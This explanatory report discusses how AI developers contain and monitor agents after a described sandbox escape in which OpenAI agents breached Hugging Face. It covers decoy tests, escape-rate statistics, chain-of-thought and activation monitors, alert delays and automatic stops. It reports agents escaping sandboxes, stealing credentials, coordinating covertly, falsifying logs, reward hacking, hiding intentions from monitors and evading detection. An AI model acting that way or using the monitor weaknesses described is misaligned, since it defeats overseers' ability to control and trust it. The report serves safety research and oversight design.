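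Instructions may affect the tendency as much as training does. The agents in July worked without the system prompts that OpenAI uses in production. Running the decoy tasks with and without those prompts would show how much they reduce the tendency, but containment would still be necessary even if the effect were very large. If the prompts were to cut Sol's rate a hundredfold, from 56% to 0.56%, one would still expect about 56 attempts in 10,000 runs of equally tempting tasks.

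### How much a zero proves

A result of zero is easy to misread. Imagine that testers make 300 independent attempts to escape from an environment and all of them fail. If the true escape rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no escapes would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

An escape rate much above 1% would make 300 failed escape attempts in a row very unlikely, but the result does not rule out a rate of 1%, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would produce ten escapes on average.

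If n attempts produce no escape, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest escape rate at 95% confidence | Average escapes in 1,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The same arithmetic applies to Astra's observed rate of zero in the decoy tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the bound because the company's announcement does not give the number of tests. Astra's true rate could be as high as nearly 6% if there were 50 tests, but at most about 0.1% if there were 3,000.

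The bound also holds only if the real runs resemble the tests. If a new model can find a flaw that the tested model could not, it may escape in most of its runs, and the earlier 300 failures would not have predicted this. More attempts by the tested model would not help, because they would only make the estimate of that model's escape rate more precise.

The same thing can happen when the model is no stronger than the attacker used in the test but works differently. An attacker that works alone for an hour is a poor substitute for a thousand agents that work for days and leave each other notes, as the agents at OpenAI did.

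Finally, 300 attempts by copies of one model are rarely independent, because the copies tend to try the same approaches. If the attempts included only 30 distinct approaches, using 30 in the formula would be more realistic and would raise the bound from 1% to almost 10%. Testers can learn more from the same budget by varying the models, the instructions and the starting conditions.

### Whether models recognise the tests

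Astra might have left the decoys alone because it identified them as decoys. A poorly protected system next to an almost impossible task looks suspicious, especially after the Hugging Face incident had been in the news for weeks. OpenAI had also put special emphasis on training Astra to stay within its authorised scope, so the test may have resembled situations from that training. Astra might behave less well in an unfamiliar situation.

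Sol attacked the decoys more than half the time, which suggests that the set-up was not obviously artificial. This is only weak evidence that Astra could not tell it was artificial, because Astra is more capable and may notice things that Sol does not.

A decoy test can also overstate the danger if the model recognizes it, because a model that believes nothing is real may take more risks. When Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software during one of Anthropic's tests, it had persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

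*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes telling the model that OpenAI staff are watching its progress closely, then checking whether it misbehaves less. If it does, the model probably knows that it is acting against the researchers' wishes. Tests in which a model suspects it is being watched would then also understate how much it misbehaves at other times. An unchanged rate of misbehavior would be harder to interpret, since the model might have assumed all along that somebody was watching.

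OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds beyond which work may not proceed, according to The Indian Express. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

The most convincing reply is to avoid relying on the model's good behaviour. A high rate of attempts to cross the boundary is useful evidence because it reveals a tendency that developers can work on. A rate of zero is weaker evidence and should never be a reason to loosen the boundary.

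Red-teaming the boundary suffers less from this problem, since the attackers already know they are in a test. They might still not try their hardest, because of poor instructions or a learned reluctance to attack. Testers can check for this by planting known flaws in the copy of the environment. If the attackers find only six of ten planted flaws, they have probably missed some of the real ones too.

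### Checks from outside

Outsiders have confirmed that some of the flaws are real. Brotli is included in Node.js, a popular system for running web software, whose maintainers rated the Brotli flaw as high severity and credited OpenAI's researchers with reporting it. A day after the corrected versions appeared, researchers at the security company Imperva reported that they had successfully used the flaw to attack an older version of Node.js, according to Diario TI. So OpenAI's attackers were good enough to find serious problems in widely used software. But public records of repaired flaws cannot show whether OpenAI's own environment is now secure.

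METR and Redwood reviewed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, which was too early to test the containment that OpenAI described in October. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

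More outside work is planned. OpenAI announced on 2 November that researchers from the security company Cathedral would work with its staff, using OpenAI's models to challenge its defences. They may try approaches that OpenAI's teams would not, though their attacks will be limited by what the same models can do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. The four firms' announced projects concern the models' alignment and the monitoring, and none is described as an attempt to break out of the sandbox.

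So far, OpenAI is the only source for the scale of the campaign, the claim about routes to the internet and the decoy results. It had reason to present them favourably, because it was explaining why it had resumed training. But it also published unflattering findings, including the escapes from virtual machines, which makes its account more believable. An independent team could test the central claim by attacking an isolated copy of the environment with the strongest available model, then publishing the number of attempts, the time allowed and every success, including those the monitors caught.

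## Monitoring a run through the model's chain of thought

Testing an environment beforehand can't prove that a model will stay inside it, so developers also need to monitor the run. People can read only a small part of the output, because an evaluation may have thousands of agents working at once, each producing pages of reasoning and commands. Even the investigators who spent six days on the Hugging Face incident left most of the reading to an AI model. Developers therefore use AI systems to monitor the agents, and call in staff when a monitor finds something serious.

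A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, usually along with its actions. OpenAI had used such monitors for some time but expanded them greatly after the incident and described the new system in August 2026.

### From a suspicious thought to a paused run

An agent in a cyber evaluation might have to exploit a flaw in one program inside its sandbox. After two hours without success, it might write in its reasoning that the package mirror, which is not part of the task, may have an outside connection, and that it will try to get administrator rights there.

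OpenAI's system starts with activation classifiers. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that make up its internal state. An activation classifier scores how closely these numbers resemble those of a model doing something of concern, such as breaking into a system. Such classifiers usually need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. OpenAI runs its classifiers at every token, so the score could rise while the agent is still writing about its plan, before it sends anything to the mirror.

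A high score is only a reason to look more closely, especially in a cyber evaluation, where the assigned task is itself to attack software. The system passes the case to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and using more computing power than the last. They check the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A quick investigator might read the last few steps and notice that the mirror is not the assigned target. A more thorough one might read from the start of the run and find that the agent had tested the mirror's connections an hour earlier, which would make an innocent mistake less likely.

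If the concern holds up, the system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity. A likely violation of a critical security boundary, such as this one, gets the highest priority, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people who answer the page can end the experiment immediately. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

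This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. In June, responders traced an alert to a cyber evaluation and then let the evaluation go on. Under the new rule, they would also have had to show that the alert was harmless.

If staff cannot clear a flag in time, OpenAI says the teams are "expected to pause the activity", so the rule still depends on people following it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the run stops, which makes the pause sound automatic. OpenAI gave no error rates for the separate stages in August, and promised a more detailed post about the system.

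### What reasoning adds to logs, and logs to reasoning

A log of actions records what an agent did but often not why. In May, an agent left a request for other agents on the package mirror. The log would have shown a small file written to a server that the agent had permission to use. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that another agent might have the file it needed and might read the request. A monitor with access only to the log would have had to open the small file and work out who it was for.

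Reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. According to OpenAI's timeline of the incident, agents had staged a way to run commands on Hugging Face's production systems by 15:31 UTC on 11 July and first used it at 16:07. A monitor that identified the purpose of these preparations would have had 36 minutes to raise the alarm before the first command.

Some misbehaviour leaves few traces in the log. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning detected models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up when a problem was too hard. An agent that gives up may submit an answer that looks much like an honest attempt, so the difference may show only in its reasoning. In a later study of several models, OpenAI found that monitoring reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring actions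 and final outputs alone in almost every setting, though no monitor was perfect.

Logs record an action whether or not the model wrote about it. When agents misused their internet access at the AI Security Institute (AISI), security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI, an agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff could tell the traffic was suspicious without reading the agent's reasoning.

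A log also records mistakes that the model doesn't notice. The Claude model described earlier, which submitted an online form several times, expected a confirmation page before anything was final. A monitor reading only its reasoning would probably have concluded that the model intended to stop in time, but the log would have shown the submissions.

Logs are useful only if the agent cannot change them. OpenAI found that models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide from the automated grader how they had obtained an answer. The models were very explicit about this in their reasoning, which revealed the attempts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but METR found false entries in some of the transcripts it examined. Both findings could be correct if agents added false entries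 but could not remove what the system had recorded. Either way, a separate system outside the agent's control should record what crosses the sandbox's boundary.

A monitor that reads one run at a time can still miss what a group of agents is doing. One agent's note asking for a missing file looks minor, and so does another agent's reply, but hundreds of such notes amount to a communication channel between runs that are supposed to be separate. OpenAI is developing rules for escalating unauthorised coordination across agents or runs. To apply them, monitors will have to compare records from different runs as well as read each run in full.

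### Which runs OpenAI monitors

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the highest-risk work. Its announcement of 18 August lists this work as internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered high-risk because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Its incident report describes a narrower focus on employees' use of frontier models for coding "rather than research workloads". By either account, many runs with tools had no such monitoring.

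This gap included the cyber evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI had treated everyday use and training as more dangerous than evaluation, although an evaluation can give a model the same tools with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also said that the current system would have caught the agents if it had been running, which implies that the system was not running.

The gap in coverage may not be the full explanation. Agents began using the package mirror to exchange messages during training in May, and the monitoring was supposed to focus on some frontier training. Perhaps it did not cover those runs, or the monitors missed the behaviour, or an alert did not reach anyone who acted on it. Each problem would need a different remedy, and broader coverage would fix only the first.

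The table compares coverage before and after the incident. "Inference" means running a model to produce output, for any purpose.

| Kind of work | Before July 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | A focus for frontier models, but not every run | Required for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluations with tools | No general requirement | Required for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
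| Employees' use of frontier models as coding agents | A main focus | Included in the expanded programme |
| Any other internal inference with tools | Partly covered | Required for Astra |

The rule for Astra is the broadest, since it now requires monitoring even for runs that are neither training nor evaluation, such as when a researcher connects Astra to a shell to tidy up some data. According to OpenAI, the monitors read Astra's chain of thought and can trigger a security response to review and interrupt high-risk activity.

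According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use of the model with tools. The card describes alignment as the primary way to prevent such behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. During a capability test, testers have to rely more on monitoring because the blocking safeguards are off.

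A threshold based on Sol's capability requires someone to judge how capable an unfinished model is. A version saved partway through training may pass Sol's level between two assessments. It would be safer to monitor every run in which a model has tools by default and exempt models known to be weak. OpenAI's stated goal is to monitor all such workloads, which would largely remove this problem.

Developers also need to check that rules about monitoring coverage are followed in practice, since METR and Redwood found a way around the monitoring that summer. A developer could compare the number of runs that start each day with the number whose reasoning and actions reach the monitor. Any difference would indicate unmonitored runs to investigate, but the comparison would not expose an agent that hides some of its actions within a monitored run.

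### Monitoring at AISI and Anthropic

After its July incident, AISI said that dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the agents' actions sooner, and that it was introducing such monitoring. Blocking is harder than OpenAI's sequence of alert, page and pause, because the system has to judge an action before it takes effect.

AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. Such a tool helps people who receive an alert and must quickly understand a run that may contain thousands of steps.

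Anthropic drew a similar lesson about watching logs during a run, and it too has chosen blocking, in the updated web tools described earlier.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If the agents in an evaluation use 1,000 hours of processor time, monitoring them takes about 200 more. This share varies substantially between workloads, so a single evaluation could need much more or less.

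The 20% figure is relative to the inference being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing power. If a company monitored a quarter of its inference, the same rate would add 5% to its total inference. OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors, according to The Next Web. In August, before OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra, a spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring because the cost came from internal research.

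Developers use several stages because a thorough investigator may cost as much to run as the agent it is investigating. Having it read every run in full would then double the total cost, so a cheaper first stage selects the runs it reads. If it reads one run in 200, the investigator adds only 0.5% to the cost.

Adding a fifth to computing costs is a lot, but it seems reasonable for tests of dangerous capabilities, because these are a small part of a developer's work and a breach can stop research for weeks. The overhead will be harder to defend for routine training, where a company may be tempted to save money by making the first stage of monitoring less sensitive. If the bill then falls, the reason might be that investigators are seeing fewer of the bad runs.

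### Why most first alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's system.

Suppose that 10 runs out of 100,000 are bad. The first stage catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms

99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500 false alarms

Only 9 of the 509 alarms are true. If staff spent half an hour on each alarm, they would need about 255 hours, nearly all of it on runs with nothing wrong. They would probably also get used to dismissing alarms, and might then give a true one little attention.

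Now add a second stage that keeps 95% of the true alarms and removes 99% of the false ones:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| After the second stage | About 8.6 | About 5 | 63% |

Staff now have about 14 alarms to investigate, which would take seven hours, and most of them are worth the time. But the two stages together catch slightly fewer of the bad runs, about 86% compared with 90% for the first stage alone, because the second stage can reject a true alarm but cannot recover a run that the first stage missed.

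These results depend heavily on how common bad runs are. Anthropic found six in about 141,000 runs, or about four in 100,000. At that rate, the same detectors would leave roughly 3.6 true alarms and 5 false ones per 100,000 runs, so most alarms would be false. If one run in 100 were bad, they would leave 855 true alarms and still only about 5 false ones. A developer therefore cannot judge a monitor by the share of its alarms that are true, because that share falls when the model behaves well.

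It may be worth accepting more false alarms to catch more bad runs. Suppose a more sensitive first stage catches 99% of the bad runs but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. After the second stage, about 9.4 true and 20 false alarms remain. Staff catch nearly one more bad run but have to deal with 15 more false alarms, which takes seven and a half hours. That extra work is worthwhile for a cyber evaluation that could damage another organisation's systems. But the automated investigators would have to read about four times as many runs, which would raise the computing cost.

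The calculation also assumes that the second stage can recognise the bad runs the first stage flags. An activation classifier might respond to something in the model's internal state that the model's written reasoning leaves out. An investigator that relies on that reasoning may find an innocent explanation and dismiss a correct alarm. Investigators should therefore give weight to the agent's actions and be slow to clear a strong signal just because the text looks harmless.

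Checking for bad runs that the monitor missed is difficult. In the example, the first stage misses one bad run among the roughly 99,500 it does not flag, and a random sample of 1,000 of these would have about a 1% chance of including it. Testers can learn more by feeding the monitor recordings of known bad runs, mixed in with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the bad runs reach a person.

### What should count as a bad run

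The arithmetic depends on agreement about which runs are bad, but the line between a clever solution and misconduct can be unclear. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want a model to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts. Most of the cheating it observed involved finding answers on public websites or in the version history of files, which spoils a test result but usually harms nobody.

Cheating is also common. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If every case paged the on-call staff, they would get little sleep and might soon stop taking the pages seriously.

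OpenAI deals with this by ranking alerts by severity and paging staff around the clock only for the most serious. For training, it is also setting thresholds to separate behaviour that needs immediate containment from behaviour it can correct during the run or before the next one. If an agent looks up an answer in an old version of a file, the incident could go into a report the next morning, but an attempt to take over the package mirror needs immediate attention, even if the agent does it for the same reason.

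The testers should give the monitor a list of the systems the agent may attack, so that it can flag an attack on anything else as a violation. If it were instructed to flag any attempt to exploit software, it would flag almost every run in ExploitGym. Making the list requires more preparation for each evaluation, but the people who approve the run need the same list anyway.

### An hour against agents that work in minutes

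If the alert and the staff's check each take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the system surfaces the activity. The real delay may be longer, because the hour excludes the time before the monitor detects anything and some alerts may miss OpenAI's 30-minute target.

Agents can do a lot in that time. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face that exploited a weakness in its systems. Three minutes later, according to OpenAI's timeline, one of Hugging Face's production machines had disclosed internal configuration data. By 05:04, credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the channel the agents used to communicate. This took 29 minutes, so an alert that met OpenAI's target could still have arrived after the credentials had spread.

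Agents took over the package mirror just as quickly. They obtained an administrator's key at 20:15 on 26 June and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. Ending the agents' runs at that point would have left both accounts available to other agents, so responders also have to revoke credentials and look for anything the agents left behind.

An alert delayed by an hour would still have come in time to prevent the breach of Hugging Face if the monitors had caught an early step. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and ran their first command on Hugging Face's production systems about 88 hours later. OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach is therefore plausible, although OpenAI made the assessment itself when it already knew what to look for. An hour's delay is tolerable when an agent starts looking for a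 way out, but much too long once it has somebody else's credentials.

The escape of 20 September, when the automatic stop failed, shows that a quick alert may not stop a run quickly. Organisations should measure the time from the first forbidden action to the last, because measuring only detection time can miss a slow response.

A system can remove the delay by holding an action until a monitor approves it. OpenAI's auto-review system does this for customers, checking actions that need extra permissions before they take effect. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Checking every action this way would slow the agents down. At three seconds per check, a run with 1,000 actions would take 50 minutes longer, and a cyber evaluation with a time limit might then understate what the model can do.

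Testers could limit the delay by holding only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, such as a request to an outside server or a change to a shared service. Commands that affect only the agent's own container could run immediately, and the monitor could check them a little later. Mistakes would matter most at the boundary, but few actions in a well-designed test should need to cross it, so checking those actions first would add little delay.

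### Stopping a run without waiting for a person

People miss pages, fall asleep or hesitate to end an expensive experiment. In August, OpenAI was working on infrastructure that would automatically end an evaluation if the staff who are paged do not respond within a short period. Staff who respond could still keep the run going while they investigate.

A stricter system would stop the run as soon as the monitor flags it and let staff decide whether to restart it. With the illustrative figures above, stopping after the first stage would interrupt about 500 harmless runs out of 100,000, and stopping after the second would interrupt about five. Both numbers are low enough for an evaluation, since even 500 is only 0.5% of the runs and testers can repeat most of the interrupted ones.

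Stopping is much more disruptive if one alarm halts all training. A large training run might include 10 million attempts at tasks. At five false alarms per 100,000 attempts, the monitors would raise 500 false alarms, and stopping all training each time would make the work almost impossible. The system could instead automatically end only the attempt that triggered the alarm and page staff to decide whether to stop the others. It would need to stop more than that one attempt if several attempts showed the same behaviour, or if an agent had already reached a service that other agents use.

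Researchers usually lose less by pausing a run than by ending it. If the system saves the state of the sandbox, researchers can continue from the same point after a false alarm, and investigators can examine the files and running programs after a real one. The pause must also cut the sandbox's network connections, because a program the agent started may keep running after the model stops producing text.

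Automatic stops also affect the test's result. The monitor is most likely to interrupt runs in which the model tries something unusual, and some of those might have succeeded legitimately. Counting all stopped runs as failures would make the model look less capable than it is. Leaving them out could distort the score in either direction, depending on how many would have succeeded. Testers should report the number of stopped runs separately and examine them by hand, particularly when the score is close to a threshold that determines how strong the safeguards must be.

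### Ending all runs of one kind

When one agent finds a way out of its test environment, others with the same model, task or environment may find it too. Stopping only the agent that triggered the alert could leave hundreds of others running, so in July AISI's staff ended all related runs and disabled internal access to their most capable models.

OpenAI overlooked one version of its research models in July. It has since been developing tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task.

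Responders need more than one way to select which runs to stop because they may not know at first what the affected runs have in common. Stopping every ExploitGym run would have stopped both models involved in the Hugging Face incident in that evaluation, but agents in other cyber evaluations had also got onto the internet. Stopping every run of the research model would have stopped those agents but left GPT-5.6 Sol running. A sensible response would first stop all runs in either group, then resume those that staff can show to be unaffected.

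A broad pause halts more legitimate work than any single alarm does, so the person on duty must know in advance that they have the authority to order one. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. Many people should be able to stop activity, because an unnecessary pause delays research by hours, but only a few should be able to restart it.

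The tools also depend on accurate labels. If a researcher starts a cyber evaluation under a general label, a command to stop all cyber evaluations won't stop it. The identifiers that OpenAI's Control Room requires for every research job help only if they point to the correct model and task. Operators can test the labels by starting a few harmless runs under different teams, ordering a stop for that kind of run, and checking whether any are still going a minute later.

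## How reliably chain-of-thought monitors catch misbehaviour

The detection rates in the calculations above are illustrative. Real rates are hard to measure because serious misbehaviour is rare and nobody has a complete list of the cases a monitor missed. Researchers therefore build tests in which they already know what the model did, and count how often the monitor judges it correctly.

### What testers plant and what the monitor sees

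Guan and colleagues developed a set of monitorability tests at OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the same set. It contains three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to work out whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
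- Outcome tests use tasks where the testers can reliably check some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that property.

Outcome tests most closely resemble a monitor's job during a dangerous evaluation. Intervention tests can pick up subtler influences, but they are noisy because a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, even without a hint. OpenAI treats an intervention result as unreliable if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect, and an outcome result as unreliable if there are fewer than three cases of the behaviour. Three is a low minimum, since missing one of three cases lowers the detection rate by 33 percentage points.

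The monitor is a second language model that answers a question about the run. To measure how much the reasoning adds, OpenAI compares the monitor's results when it sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. How much the reasoning adds also depends on the monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues on predicting whether a model's answer is correct. They found that the value of seeing the reasoning changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether it could see the original question.

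### Combining hits and false alarms into a score

A monitor that flags every run catches all the misbehaviour, and a monitor that flags nothing raises no false alarms. Neither is any use, so a score has to reflect both kinds of error. OpenAI uses g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. It equals the share of bad runs that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad runs and clears 95% of the harmless ones scores:

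0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Unlike the share of alarms that are correct, this score does not depend on how common bad runs are, so testers can use a much higher proportion of bad runs than they would see in practice.

g-mean² treats missed bad runs and false alarms as equally important. If one monitor flags 90% of bad runs and clears 99.5% of harmless ones, while another flags 99.5% and clears 90%, both score about 0.896. In 100,000 runs of which ten are bad, the first would raise about 500 false alarms and the second about 10,000. A developer deciding how many people to put on call needs to know the two rates separately.

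### How faithfulness differs from monitorability

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning step as faithful when it reflects the internal computation that produces the model's output. It defines behaviour as monitorable if a given type of monitor can detect it more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model.

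Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour. For example, an agent that cannot get its program to work might write that, because the deadline is close, it will make the test report success without running the program. If there is no deadline and the agent would have cheated anyway, the reason it gives is false and its reasoning is unfaithful. A monitor can still catch the agent because the reasoning describes the fake result.

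A monitor can also fail to understand reasoning that contains the relevant information. Li and colleagues had three open-weight models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and judged whether each analysis was correct. On the smallest model's analyses, the jury matched the human verdict 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common verdict would have matched it 53% of the time. The jury recognised only four of 34 incorrect analyses by the three models as incorrect. Two human reviewers agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either.

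That jury was looking for technical mistakes, and a model that makes an honest mistake has no bad intention to write down. The result therefore does not indicate how often a monitor would miss an attempted escape. It is more relevant to an agent that gives a confident but wrong technical argument for why an action is harmless.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave models hints that appealed to an authority, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. However, a rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success did not show that access to the reasoning had helped.

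### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers often measure faithfulness by giving a model a hint, selecting the cases where the hint changed its answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic did this in 2025 with the reasoning models of the time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and nonprofits, cites that study as evidence that written reasoning is incomplete.

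*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger test of 12 models from March 2026. On average, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint had influenced the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. Part of the variation comes from how the reasoning was graded. A different grading method changed the scores of the three best models by about 8 to 10 percentage points, raising two and lowering the third.

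A hint can change an answer without the model having to think about it, while breaking into another organisation's systems takes a long series of steps, so tests with hints do not show that monitors miss about 30% of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's propensity to think out loud and its need to do so. A model may write down its reasons or leave them out on an easy question, but on a hard enough task it has to use its written reasoning as working memory, because it cannot keep all the intermediate results in its internal state. Most tests with hints use simple questions and do not separate propensity from need.

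MonitorBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, supports this distinction. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning.

Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on each step of the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in most general-purpose models fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. The preprint attributes the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning. The tasks included judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving school-level mathematics problems, both of which capable models can often do with little written reasoning. The low figures may therefore be weak evidence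 about an agent that spends days looking for a way out of a sandbox.

### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

In its 2025 work on reward hacking, OpenAI tested monitors on actual misbehaviour by having GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable frontier model during training. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes one case in which the model had to write a complex test function. After identifying that the grader checked only whether the tests completed successfully, the model wrote a function that always reported success. Such plans often appeared openly in its reasoning. Two ways of cheating had affected nearly all of the training environments, and staff had to fix the flaws by hand.

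OpenAI then tried penalising the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and carried on cheating.

This finding makes sense because developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final result, so the model has little reason to make its reasoning look innocent. Once they penalise bad reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving properly or by leaving its plan to cheat out of its reasoning, which preserves the reward for cheating. A developer who watched only the number of alarms would see it fall and might conclude that the training had worked.

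Korbak and colleagues warn that milder pressure may have a similar effect. A developer might reward short reasoning, or train final answers to look good to a judge, and some of that training could carry over to the reasoning. Over several rounds of training, even fixing the flaws a monitor finds may favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI found in later tests that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model in September 2026, writes less reasoning than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the model's reduced monitorability among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

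OpenAI plots the scores against the length of the reasoning or output, instead of giving one figure for the change. On average across the tests, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol was:

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Consistently higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

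The bottom row matters most in practice because OpenAI's production monitors have access to everything. Astra's reasoning was less revealing, and its more revealing actions did not make up for that.

The results for monitors that saw only the reasoning varied from test to test:

| Test | Astra compared with Sol | Main reason, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive Actions | Lower, even when the reasoning was long | The reasoning gave an explanation that seemed unrelated to the planted influence |
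| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Lower, even when the reasoning was long | The same |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | Lower when the reasoning was short | Mostly where the monitor drew the line between cheating and acceptable work, and to a lesser extent Astra's milder descriptions of its workarounds |
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | Lower overall, but the gap largely closed at longer lengths | Astra's reasoning was more often very short or empty |
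| ShadeArena, in which the model has a hidden second task | Lower overall, but the gap largely closed at longer lengths | The same |
| Confirmation Consent | Slightly higher | Few usable cases, and disagreements between the monitor and the grader |

Comparing reasoning of equal length helps explain the fall, but it makes Astra look better than it would in a real run, where a monitor has to work with however much reasoning the model writes. When OpenAI set both models to medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less and scored lower on almost every test.

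Some of Astra's gains in the tests that showed only actions are real improvements, because in two tests its final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. In ShadeArena, however, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid the leak less well. OpenAI says this did not reflect a weaker intention to hide it.

The monitor in these comparisons was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may interpret reasoning in its own style more easily. That would exaggerate the gap. Testers could check this by repeating the comparisons with another company's model as the monitor.

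### Hidden reasoning and control over reasoning

A model could in principle hide its real reasoning in a code inside ordinary text, which is called steganography. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can do this. It gave Astra a programming job and, at the same time, a mathematics problem to solve secretly. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw everything always noticed. The monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, so the test shows that Astra could not conceal long reasoning when the monitor had instructions on what to look for. Detection is harder in an ordinary run, where the monitor has no such hint.

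In adversarial tests, where OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could sometimes evade the monitors.

OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, but there are now more such tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if it saw some of the problems in training. Even so, a monitor cannot rely on Astra needing to write down a short plan.

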